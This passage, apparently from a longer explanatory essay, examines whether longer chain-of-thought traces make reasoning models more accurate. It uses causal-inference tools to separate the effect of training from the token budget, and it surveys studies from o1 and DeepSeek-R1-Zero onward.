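# Does longer reasoning make AI models more accurate? Separating learned reasoning behaviour from the compute budget

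## Reasoning models and their scaling curves

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate work, called a trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. It produces text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, warns against taking the word "reasoning" literally, because it means only that the model outputs such a trace. Test-time compute, or inference compute, is the computation a model uses while answering rather than during training. Researchers usually measure it in tokens, because a longer trace takes more computation to write. A scaling curve plots accuracy against test-time compute, usually on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies the compute by the same factor. These curves mostly rise, and people use them to forecast how much more test-time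 compute will improve accuracy, but whether those forecasts are reliable depends on why the curves rise.

Many developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code with tests. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make text resembling the successful attempts more probable. The standard recipe doesn't grade the reasoning trace, so training can favour any kind of trace that raises the share of correct answers. In practice it has favoured long traces with a lot of checking and backtracking.

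### The o1 plots and the R1-Zero run

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) included two scatter plots of accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question contest for strong high-school students. One plotted accuracy against training compute and the other against test-time compute. Accuracy was measured as pass@1, the share of problems a model solves with a single attempt at each. In both plots, accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with compute on a logarithmic scale.

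OpenAI left the numbers off both horizontal axes. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that each axis covers almost exactly a hundredfold range. By his estimate, a hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised o1's accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. OpenAI's post gives no trace lengths for the points on the training-compute chart, so it doesn't show how much o1's answers lengthened as training went on.

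DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published that missing curve for its own model four months later. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training of R1-Zero, which had reinforcement learning and nothing else on top of a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. At each of 10,400 steps the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. The algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), scored every attempt against the others in its group of 16:

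$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$. The attempt's text becomes more probable if $A_i$ is positive and less probable if it is negative. Over the run, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (Early summaries, including *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give 71.0%, the figure in the paper's first version.) Mean response length rose over the same steps, from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

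DeepSeek measured R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME but its response length on the training questions, so the two curves describe different problems. At about step 8,200, DeepSeek also doubled the token limit per attempt, from 32,768 to 65,536, after which accuracy and length both jumped. Words such as "verify", "mistake" and "wait" became five to seven times as frequent in the traces over the run. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Accuracy, length, reflective language and the token limit therefore all increased during the same run.

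Both documents are now dated. By July 2026, Raschka could describe reasoning models as a standard part of model releases. But the two documents set the pattern for later plots, which have the same ambiguity.

### Serial and parallel compute

A model can use more tokens on a problem in two basic ways. Serial compute extends a single trace, where later tokens can build on earlier ones. Parallel compute produces many separate attempts, which a rule such as majority vote then combines. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *s1*, using the terms "sequential" and "parallel". Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, add search over unfinished attempts, where a controller drops weak ones and extends promising ones.

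OpenAI's announcement includes both serial and parallel compute. The right-hand plot is usually read as showing serial compute, and the headline scores add parallel compute. On the AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when the most common of 64 answers counted, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000. DeepSeek's finished model, R1, went from 79.8% to 86.7% by majority vote. At least one of 64 attempts was right on 90.0% of the problems, which is the highest score a perfect selector could have achieved with those attempts.

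The usual evidence that one long reasoning trace (serial scaling) uses compute better than many short attempts (parallel scaling) is weaker than it seems. DeepSeek gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, 16 attempts at each of a set of 2024 competition problems. At 711 tokens per attempt, it used about 11,400 tokens per problem, more than R1's average of 8,793. Voting barely improved on GPT-4o's single-attempt score of 24.7%, while R1 scored 61.8%. Muennighoff and colleagues found that voting over 64 answers from a standard model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, still scored below s1-32B, which is the same model after further training on 1,000 reasoning traces. They took this as support for serial over parallel scaling. But in both comparisons the winning model had reasoning training as well as a longer trace, so we don't know how much of its advantage came from the longer trace.

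### Five plots that share a name

Hariri and colleagues give a formal definition of a scaling curve:

$$G(B) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\xi}\left[\,U_x(\hat{o}_B(x;\xi))\,\right]$$

Here $B$ is the budget, $x$ is a problem drawn from some set of tasks, and $\hat{o}_B$ is the output of an inference procedure that may spend up to $B$. The randomness in that procedure is $\xi$, and $U_x$ is the score, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The model stays fixed while the budget varies. The definition does not require $G$ to rise with the budget. People call at least five kinds of plot "scaling curves", and not all of them fit this definition.

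**Training checkpoints.** A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at some point in training. Each point on R1-Zero's curves and the left-hand o1 plot is a different checkpoint, with training steps or training compute on the horizontal axis. The weights differ from point to point, and so does everything else that training affects, including trace length, reasoning behaviour and how reliably the model puts its answer in the required format. Open models show the same pattern. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), 80 iterations of training more than tripled the score of a small model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, while its responses grew from around 300 tokens to over 1,200.

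Testing one model under different token budgets keeps its weights fixed. Muennighoff and colleagues varied how long s1-32B could write, partly by budget forcing (cutting a trace off, or adding "Wait" when the model tries to stop). Extending the traces raised its AIME score from 50% to 57% before the curve flattened. The budget affects more than length, because a small budget interrupts unfinished work and a forced extension makes the model continue past the point where it would have stopped, sometimes into repetitive loops. A budget also sets only the maximum length. A model with 30,000 tokens available may stop after 5,000, so plotting accuracy against the budget can give a quite different curve from plotting it against the number of tokens used.

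**One model at different effort settings.** OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released in July 2026, came in three sizes with roughly five or six settings each. The curve's horizontal axis may show the setting itself or the resulting token count or dollar cost. A model's weights are the same at every setting, but developers train it to respond differently to each one, so a higher setting can change how the model works as well as how much it writes. A setting can also change how the compute is arranged. According to Raschka, the "Ultra" setting uses about as much effort as "Max" and splits the work among four subagents.

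Some charts plot many models together, with each point a different system and the horizontal axis usually showing cost or tokens per task. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) examines a well-known chart of o1 and its successor o3 on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. The o3 points are far higher than the o1 points, but also far to their right. The high-compute version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much compute as the low-compute version of o1, and the chart never shows the two models at the same cost. OpenAI had also tuned o3 on the benchmark. A line through such points combines the effect of compute with that of every other difference between the models, and sometimes the points show no upward trend. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of AI agents on security work, Claude Opus 4.8 got the top score on a defensive benchmark at lower cost and with fewer tokens,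 and higher spending did not reliably lead to better results.

**Agents with growing budgets.** An agent works through many rounds of model output and tool use. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a UK AI Security Institute study, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave agents total budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. These budgets included both the tokens the model read and those it wrote. In the main experiment, each model call had a fixed allowance of 16,000 reasoning tokens, so using more tokens in total mostly meant more rounds of work rather than a longer uninterrupted trace. Once the working text passed 130,000 tokens, a summary replaced the earlier turns. Agents could submit up to 999 answers, and in one of the two conditions they learned whether each was correct. A rise on the curve can therefore come from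 the extra rounds, the summaries, the repeated submissions or the feedback.

The agent plots have an advantage over the cross-model chart because the points on each curve come from the same model weights. McFadyen and colleagues draw cumulative curves, which show what the same runs had achieved by each token count. *Beyond Success Rate* recommends a similar method for budget claims in general, keeping the model, benchmark and completed trace the same and applying the lower budget afterwards. Neither method shows how an agent would have behaved if it had known from the start that its budget was small.

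### Two readings of a rising curve

The shape of the scaling curve does not show why accuracy rises. Forethought points out that accuracy also rises in a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis, between about 20% and 80%, with plain repeated sampling, where a system tries a problem hundreds of times and keeps the best result. OpenAI's published o1 data offer little evidence of how much o1 improves on repeated sampling.

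On one reading, longer traces themselves make models more accurate. They leave room for intermediate results, second attempts and catching errors, and on this view training matters mainly because it lets a model use that room. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* makes the most developed numerical case. It compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which Ord assumed was its base. Ord plotted the reasoning model's score against tokens and measured how far below that line the base model fell at its own length. That gap is what training added with tokens held fixed, and the rest of the gain comes from longer traces.

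| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens (points) | Gain from longer traces (points) | Share from longer traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (contest mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* offers a rival estimate, which equates the gain from the first reasoning models with roughly a tenfold increase in pre-training compute on similar benchmarks. Ord reports that Anson Ho and Arden Berg, who wrote it, credit about half the gain to training and half to extra tokens. They estimated training's share by switching off the reasoning model's "thinking". Ord objects that even then the model wrote about twice as much as the base model, so some of the gain they credit to training came from extra tokens. His objection seems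 right, though limited.

Ord's own split has a different problem, because it depends on the trace length at which one measures the effect of training. The 6 points on MATH are the effect at the base model's short length. If the base model would have gained nothing from a trace 30 times as long, then training accounts for all 34 points at that length. Ord grants that reinforcement learning made the longer traces productive, so the figures are compatible with attributing most of the gain to training.

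On the other reading, training produces both the accuracy and the tokens. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, and the model picks up habits, such as checking its work and trying another approach, that take more tokens. Length would then be largely a by-product, and adding more of it without the habits should do little. Several results fit this reading. DeepSeek's first attempts, on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, produced longer, more repetitive responses with no meaningful gain on the AIME. *SimpleRL-Zoo* reports the same problem in Mistral-7B, which repeated itself until it hit the length limit, although most of the other models in that study gave longer responses without this problem. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), rewarding length directly made responses substantially longer but left accuracy about the same. These are all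 small models, and a large one might benefit more from the extra length.

Some of the growth in length may be a side effect of how GRPO weights each attempt. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, observe that GRPO divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per token of a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, so wrong answers tend to get longer during training. When they removed this division and a second normalisation, wrong answers stopped growing steadily longer and reasoning performance held up. How much of the growth this bias explains is disputed. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), right and wrong attempts roughly balance each other under GRPO, so the bias matters little there but considerably more under GSPO, a related algorithm.

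Liu and colleagues also report a finding that fits poorly with the simplest form of the second reading. DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote words like "wait" and "Aha" before any reinforcement learning. Such reflection was more frequent in the trained R1-Zero, but it did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. If training produces the accuracy, it may not do so through the visible signs of self-checking.

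The two readings lead to different forecasts of returns. If longer reasoning itself raises accuracy, anyone with a trained model can make it more accurate by paying for more tokens each time they use it. Ord expects roughly this future in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, because matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute. If training produces both the accuracy and the longer reasoning, a bigger token budget for an existing model may stop helping soon after its reasoning exceeds the lengths it learned to use. The next gain would then require another training run, which might well deliver it with shorter traces.

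## The causal question stated precisely

Longer reasoning makes a model more accurate if increasing the amount of reasoning, with everything else held fixed, would raise its accuracy. A curve across training checkpoints can't isolate this effect, because the weights change along with the number of tokens. Let $Y(w, b)$ be the accuracy of a model with weights $w$ and token budget $b$, averaged over a fixed set of problems and over the randomness of sampling. The prompt, the grader and the rest of the inference procedure stay the same. This is the scaling curve that Hariri and colleagues define, with the weights added as a second input.

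### Three effects

Take an early checkpoint $w_0$ and a later one $w_1$, and a small budget $b_0$ and a larger one $b_1$. The budget effect is what the larger budget adds when nobody retrains the model:

$$\Delta_{\text{budget}}(w) = Y(w,b_1) - Y(w,b_0)$$

The training effect is what the later weights add when both checkpoints get the same budget:

$$\Delta_{\text{train}}(b) = Y(w_1,b) - Y(w_0,b)$$

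The interaction is the amount by which training changes the value of the larger budget:

$$I = \Delta_{\text{budget}}(w_1) - \Delta_{\text{budget}}(w_0) = Y(w_1,b_1)-Y(w_1,b_0)-Y(w_0,b_1)+Y(w_0,b_0)$$

If $I$ is positive, the trained model gets more out of extra tokens than the earlier one did. If it is negative, the trained model gets less. (Some negative interaction is just arithmetic. A model that already scores 95% has only 5 points left to gain from anything.)

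Statisticians call the effect of one factor, with another held fixed by intervention, a controlled direct effect. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines it for two factors that an experimenter can set independently, as is the case here. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) points out that the size of such an effect generally depends on the value at which the other factor is held, unless the system is linear. So there may be no single number for "the effect of training". *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) tested small models at a range of budgets, before and after training, and found that the training effect was positive at small budgets and mostly negative at large ones.

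### What a curve across checkpoints adds together

Suppose a developer tests three successive checkpoints from a training run. The first gets a budget of 2,000 tokens and scores 30%, the second gets 4,000 and scores 50%, and the third gets 8,000 and scores 70%. Accuracy rises by 20 points with each doubling, so a straight line on a logarithmic axis predicts 90% at 16,000 tokens. But when the developer gives the third checkpoint 16,000 tokens, it scores 72%.

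The line fit the three checkpoints well, but it failed as a forecast because each earlier doubling of the budget came with more training and the last one didn't. At the final weights, raising the budget from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens adds 2 points. Another round of training might add the missing 18 points, but the curve doesn't guarantee it.

Now suppose the developer also swaps the budgets of the first and third checkpoints. These numbers are invented too:

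| | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint | 30% | 38% |
| Third checkpoint | 45% | 70% |

The original curve contained only the 30 and the 70, a gain of 40 points. How much of that came from the tokens? If we change the weights first, training adds 15 points (30 to 45) and the budget then adds 25 (45 to 70). If we change the budget first, it adds 8 points (30 to 38) and training then adds 32 (38 to 70). The budget's share of the same gain is 62.5% by one order of subtraction and 20% by the other. The two answers differ by 17 points, which is exactly the interaction:

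$$Y(w_1,b_1)-Y(w_0,b_0) = \Delta_{\text{train}}(b_0) + \Delta_{\text{budget}}(w_0) + I = 15 + 8 + 17$$

Better measurement wouldn't settle whether to credit the 17 points to the weights or the budget, because the model gains them only when it has both the later weights and the larger budget. But we can report them separately. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes a method, due to the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, that splits a total effect into the parts due to mediation alone, interaction alone, both, and neither. Suppose that the first checkpoint would write 2,000 tokens on its own and the third would write 8,000, and take 2,000 as the reference length. Then 8 of the 40 points come through length alone, none come from interaction alone, 17 need both the new weights and the longer traces, and 15 have nothing to do with length.

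Ord splits the gains from reasoning training by measuring the effect of training at the base model's short trace length, which is one of the possible orders of subtraction. An example from Pearl shows what this can miss. A patient takes aspirin only when also taking a certain drug, and the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. If we hold aspirin at the level the patient would take without the drug, which is zero, the drug appears to do nothing. If we hold it at a normal dose, the drug works. Pearl calls the first measurement a natural direct effect and the second a controlled direct effect, and both are valid. Reasoning training may well be like the drug, in that it leads the model to write long traces and improves accuracy only when traces are long.

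Because the budget $b$ is only a ceiling, traces can grow longer while $b$ stays fixed. If a developer tests every checkpoint with the same generous budget, the whole rise in accuracy is a training effect, even if the traces grew tenfold. Much of the R1-Zero run seems to fit this case, since DeepSeek raised the token limit only late in the run. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, compares R1-Zero's curve with the similar-looking curve of s1-32B. R1-Zero's curve rises because successive checkpoints learned to write more and do better. The s1-32B curve comes from one fixed model, and it rises mainly because looser limits force fewer premature answers.

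### The causal graph

A causal graph is a set of variables with an arrow from each cause to each variable it directly affects. The graph for this question has six variables: training, reasoning behaviour, problem difficulty, token budget, realised length and accuracy.

An arrow runs from training to behaviour because reinforcement learning changes how readily a model checks a result, backtracks or tries another method. Arrows run from behaviour to both length and accuracy because checking, for example, uses tokens and sometimes catches an error. There may also be an arrow directly from training to length that bypasses any useful behaviour. For example, Liu and colleagues found that the way GRPO weights attempts can make wrong answers longer.

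Difficulty affects the same three variables. Harder problems are less likely to be answered correctly, usually take more steps, and call for different kinds of work. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) labelled the mental processes in reasoning traces and found that generating hypotheses and organising information both became more common as mathematics problems got harder and traces got longer.

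Harder problems do not reliably lead to longer reasoning traces. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) reports that trace length tracks difficulty to some extent on problems close to a model's training data, but not on problems with a different structure. A model may write a lot because the question resembles ones that had long traces in training. Difficulty probably does affect length in competition mathematics, where most of the evidence comes from, because developers train models on so much of it.

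The compute budget affects reasoning length only when the model would otherwise exceed the limit. In those cases, a higher limit can raise accuracy by letting the model finish its answer, check it, or start again after a failed attempt.

Researchers still disagree about whether length directly affects accuracy, apart from the work that the tokens contain. We can leave this arrow as a question mark in the causal graph, because most of what follows holds either way.

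### Confounder across models, mediator within one

Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, describe the basic patterns in graphs like this. In a fork, one variable, the confounder, causes two others, which then move together even if neither affects the other. In a chain, one variable affects another through a third, the mediator. Adjusting for the middle variable removes the association in both patterns. This helps in a fork, where the association is misleading, but in a chain it removes part of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

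Reasoning behaviour can be the middle variable in either pattern, depending on what we compare. If we compare several models, or several checkpoints of one model, those with a stronger tendency to check their work write more and score higher. This is a fork, because reasoning behaviour raises both length and accuracy. The two would rise together even if giving any one of those models more tokens had no effect on its accuracy.

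Raising one model's token budget doesn't change its weights or its habit of checking answers, but it can give the model room to act on that habit. Suppose the model makes a sign error, reaches an answer after 3,000 tokens, and would then spend another 1,000 substituting that answer back into the equation. With a budget of 3,000 tokens it has to submit the answer unchecked, while a budget of 4,000 lets it find the error. This is a causal chain in which the larger budget leads to the check and the check leads to the correct answer.

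"Behaviour" can mean a model's tendency to check its work, which is a property of its weights, or the checks it carries out in a given trace, which also depend on the problem and the compute budget. The tendency confounds comparisons across models, while the checks mediate the effect of the budget within one model.

The question "is it the behaviour or the budget?" can therefore be badly posed. In the example, the extra 1,000 tokens help only a model that checks, and a model can check only if it has tokens left. Attributing the gain to behaviour and concluding that the budget did nothing would adjust away a mediator, while attributing it to the budget and concluding that any model would benefit would ignore the interaction.

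Narrower versions of the question do have answers, such as what the same weights would score with four times the tokens, or what the next checkpoint would score with the same tokens. A forecast of returns to inference spending needs the first, and it is easy to use the wrong number for it. *A First Course in Causal Inference* warns that changing the intermediate variable with the treatment fixed does not measure the treatment's indirect effect. Here the treatment is training and the intermediate variable is trace length. The accuracy a finished model gains from a larger token budget therefore differs from the share of training's gain that came through longer traces, and either can be large while the other is small.

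### How pooling can reverse the answer

Difficulty confounds comparisons even when the weights never change. Here is another invented example, with one model, two questions and 100 traces on each, sorted into short and long:

| | Short traces | Correct | Long traces | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 19 (95%) |
| Hard question | 20 | 4 (20%) | 80 | 24 (30%) |
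| Both together | 100 | 76 (76%) | 100 | 43 (43%) |

Long traces are more accurate than short ones by 5 points on the easy question and 10 points on the hard one, but 33 points less accurate when the two questions are pooled. This happens because most of the short traces are for the easy question and most of the long ones are for the hard question. The reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. If each length were split evenly between the two questions, short traces would average 55% and long ones 62.5%, a difference of 7.5 points.

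Question difficulty tends to make longer reasoning look harmful, because models write more on hard questions and get more of them wrong. Training tends to make it look helpful, because well-trained models write more and score higher. A dataset that pools many questions and checkpoints contains both biases, and the sign of the correlation between length and accuracy depends largely on which is stronger.

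Researchers usually control for question difficulty by comparing traces on the same question. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) collected 16 traces per question from each of ten reasoning models. They subtracted each question's average length and average accuracy, then correlated what was left. Questions that a model always got right or always got wrong dropped out, because they offered no correct and incorrect traces to compare.

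Comparing attempts at the same question removes everything that differs between questions, but the attempts themselves also differ. An early mistake may lead to thousands of tokens of unproductive reasoning and a wrong answer, in which case the mistake caused both the length and the error. Wang and Reid (2026) make this point in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, using samples from the small model Qwen3-4B. In the raw data, trace length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.252, which they attribute to the model writing more on its harder attempts. When they paired long and short traces that followed the same reasoning plan, the relationship was close to zero.

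Because that comparison holds the plan fixed, it mostly measures the effect of using more words on the same plan. A larger budget might help by letting a model replace a bad plan with a better one, and the comparison can't detect that benefit. The budget could therefore have a large effect even if the comparison finds none.

The effect also need not be the same for every question. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) sorted questions by how often a model solved them and compared accuracy across trace lengths. Accuracy varied little with length on the easy questions, which the model nearly always got right, and on the hardest, which it nearly always got wrong. On the questions in between, accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of the correct traces and was lower for shorter and longer ones. These are also correlations, so accuracy may drop at longer lengths partly because bad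 attempts tend to run long. Still, a budget effect measured on one benchmark may not hold on another with a different mix of difficulty.

### Why controlling for realised length can mislead

Comparing traces of equal length from a model before and after training is a poor way to isolate the training effect, because training also affects length. According to the textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), adjusting for variables the treatment has already affected is almost always a bad idea.

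One reason is the mediator problem again. If part of the training effect comes through longer traces, matching on length removes that part. The other reason is that length is a collider, meaning a variable affected by two others, in this case training and difficulty. Two causes that are unrelated overall become related when we look only at cases where their common effect has a certain value.

Measurements by Zavidnyi and colleagues show how severe this can get. With a budget of 64,000 tokens on AIME problems, the small model Qwen3.5-4B averaged about 27,300 tokens per answer before their training and about 5,000 after it, under a training length limit of 4,000. Traces of about 5,000 tokens are therefore ordinary for the trained model but very rare for the original, which still hadn't finished 95% of its attempts at 8,000 tokens. The few it finished early were probably on the easiest problems.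 Comparing only traces of about 5,000 tokens would therefore compare the original model's performance on easy problems with the trained model's performance on typical ones, making training look worse than it was.

Cinelli and colleagues describe the same bias in epidemiology. Babies of mothers who smoke have higher mortality overall, yet among babies with low birth weight, those of smokers have lower mortality. Smoking can cause low birth weight, but so can birth defects and malnutrition, which are more dangerous. A low-weight baby whose mother doesn't smoke is more likely to have one of these other causes. Similarly, the short trace from the original model is more likely to come from an easy problem, though this improves the outcome rather than worsening it.

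Randomising the treatment doesn't protect against this. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) notes that conditioning on such a variable in a randomised trial can produce an association even when the treatment has no effect on anyone. Cinelli and colleagues list several harmless exceptions to the textbook's rule. Matching on length would give a valid controlled effect if nothing unmeasured influenced both length and accuracy. Comparing traces on the same question gets closer to that condition, but wrong turns in the reasoning still influence both.

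It is safer to compare results by the budget a model was given and count every attempt, finished or not. Drug trials do the same when they count everyone assigned to the drug, whether or not they took it. To study the effect of length itself, researchers can assign it at random instead of observing the lengths the model produces.

Such experiments are much easier with language models than in medicine. Pearl observes that some effects are hard to estimate because they require testing the same people both with and without treatment. A saved checkpoint can attempt the same problem a thousand times under each budget, and so can an earlier checkpoint of the same model. Cost or lack of access to the earlier weights prevents most studies from testing every combination of checkpoint and budget.

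### What each design can identify

Holding a model's weights fixed does not always isolate the effect of the budget. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) varied the effort setting of eight models on the same tasks and prompts, and found that higher settings also changed how agents went about a task, including how much they verified. The study therefore soundly estimates the effect of the setting, but it can't separate the effect of the extra tokens from that of the changed behaviour. The agent runs of McFadyen and colleagues have a similar limit, since a larger budget there allows more than extra reasoning.

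Training experiments can hold the budget fixed and vary the weights. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares models that share a training setup and differ only in how training controlled their reasoning length. This isolates the effect of the length control, but not of length alone, because the control may also change the reasoning in other ways. Estimating all three quantities requires testing every set of weights at every budget, as Zavidnyi and colleagues do, and the estimates cover only the checkpoints and budgets tested.

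| Design | Budget effect at fixed weights | Training effect at fixed budget | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each checkpoint plotted at its own budget or length (R1-Zero, the left-hand o1 plot) | No | Only if all checkpoints had the same budget | No |
| Longer and shorter traces from one model on the same question (Feng and colleagues) | No; a correlation with realised length | No | No |
| Traces cut off or extended in one model (Wu; Muennighoff and colleagues) | Yes, including any damage from the interruption | No | Only if repeated on earlier weights |
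| Long and short traces with the same plan (Wang and Reid) | No; the effect of wordiness alone | No | No |
| Effort settings (Sun and colleagues) | Mixed with changes in strategy | No | No |
| Models trained differently and tested at one budget (*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*) | No | Yes, at that budget | No |
| Weights crossed with budgets (Zavidnyi and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
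| One agent with a growing total budget (McFadyen and colleagues) | Yes, for the whole agent system and not for trace length | No | No |

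## What comparisons of longer and shorter answers show

The easiest way to study trace length is to observe it without manipulating it. Researchers have a model answer a set of questions, sort the traces by length, and check which ones reach the right answer. Most of these studies find that longer traces are less accurate, the opposite of what we would expect from a rising scaling curve. Question difficulty explains part of this result.

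### Harder problems get longer traces

Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, sampled eight open models on recent AIME problems and on GPQA Diamond. The problems with the lowest average accuracy had the longest average traces, including in models without reasoning training. In *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), trace length also rose with difficulty on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On *m2sv* (2026), a test of matching maps to street-level views, Gemini 3 Pro wrote more on harder items, but two fine-tuned versions of the small model Qwen3-VL-8B wrote about the same amount at every difficulty, even though fine-tuning had made them more accurate.

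The raw difference in length between right and wrong answers can be very large. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) tested two models with 1.5 billion parameters each. On the MATH dataset, one of them, DeepScaler, averaged 2,460 tokens when it was right and 6,106 when it was wrong. But the study capped every trace at about 8,000 tokens, and a trace that hits the cap before giving an answer counts as wrong, so the cap probably explains some of the difference.

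Sorting the questions by difficulty first reduces the problem. Agarwal and colleagues split the problems at the median difficulty and each model's traces at that model's median length, then kept only problems with both short and long traces. The figures are the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Easy, short trace | Easy, long trace | Hard, short trace | Hard, long trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
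| DeepSeek-R1 | 95 | 72 | 61 | 48 |
| QwQ-32B | 91 | 70 | 58 | 58 |
| DAPO-32B | 80 | 54 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92 | 85 | 48 | 53 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75 | 63 | 22 | 45 |
| R1-32B (trained on R1's traces) | 92 | 62 | 33 | 34 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 90 | 52 | 51 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-Chat (no reasoning training) | 47 | 22 | 12 | 6 |

Short traces did better on easy problems for all eight models, but the results on hard problems are mixed. Because the problems are split into only two levels of difficulty, more of the long traces still come from the hardest of the "hard" problems, which makes long traces look worse than they are. Qwen3-32B's long traces scored 23 points higher than its short ones despite this bias, so leftover differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain the gap.

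Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference between models to the training algorithm. They say GRPO and similar methods produce models that can't sustain long traces, while GSPO, which Qwen used for Qwen3, produces models that can. The evidence for this is thin. R1-32B counts as benefiting from long traces because of a single point, and *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* found that length bias matters more under GSPO than under GRPO. But *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) also found a difference between models when it sorted answers to MATH-500 into tenths by length. Accuracy gradually fell by about 27 points for QwQ-32B, while Qwen3-30B-Thinking still got 84.4% right in its longest tenth, only a few points below its best.

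### o1-mini and o3-mini

An early comparison between model generations had the same problem with question difficulty. Ballon, Algaba and Ginis (2025), in *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models*, gave 4,428 olympiad-level problems to OpenAI's o1-mini and its successor, o3-mini. After controlling for the area of mathematics and four tiers of difficulty, they estimated that each extra 1,000 tokens went with a fall in accuracy of 3.16 percentage points for o1-mini, 1.96 for o3-mini at medium effort and 0.81 for o3-mini at high effort.

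The high setting used at least twice as many tokens as the medium one on all questions, and doubling every trace would by itself halve the slope, from 1.96 to 0.98. A smaller slope therefore doesn't show that the high setting used its tokens better. Ballon and colleagues make the same point about the stretched distribution. The extra tokens raised accuracy by about 4 points.

At medium reasoning effort, o3-mini solved more problems than o1-mini, yet the two models used almost the same number of tokens on the problems they got right. Longer traces therefore can't explain the improvement between generations. Better training is the obvious candidate, although the models may differ in other ways too.

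Ballon and colleagues offer two explanations for the falling accuracy within each model. Models may write more on problems they can't solve, or each extra step may be another chance to make a mistake. Their regression can't separate these explanations, because each tier contains roughly 1,100 problems that still differ in difficulty. *Oolong* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning over long inputs, has the same limitation. Longer traces were less often correct even when input length was held constant, and the paper suggests that harder problems may be part of the reason.

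### Ten models, one question at a time

Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing reasoning traces for the same question. They used 300 questions from HARP, a collection of US mathematics competition problems, and the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Their ten models included DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 mini and several sizes of Qwen3 and GPT-OSS.

For most of the models, shorter traces were more accurate than longer ones for the same question, in both mathematics and science. This pattern was most consistent on the harder mathematics questions. Results were mixed on the easier ones, and some DeepSeek models occasionally did better with longer traces.

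The study also measured how much of each trace was review, meaning text that checks, restates or undoes earlier work without moving the solution forward. Another model, Llama 4 Maverick, labelled each passage and agreed with human labels about 90% of the time. A larger share of review usually went with lower accuracy, but in mathematics Claude 3.7 showed the opposite pattern. A large share of review may therefore be a sign of trouble in one model but normal in another. Average length also had no consistent relationship with accuracy across the ten models, which is one reason not to pool different models on a chart.

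Sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, is another possible confounder in this study. Feng and colleagues sampled every model except Claude 3.7 at four temperatures, from 0.3 to 1.0. If higher temperatures make traces both longer and less accurate, some of the correlation between length and accuracy comes from temperature.

### Failed branches

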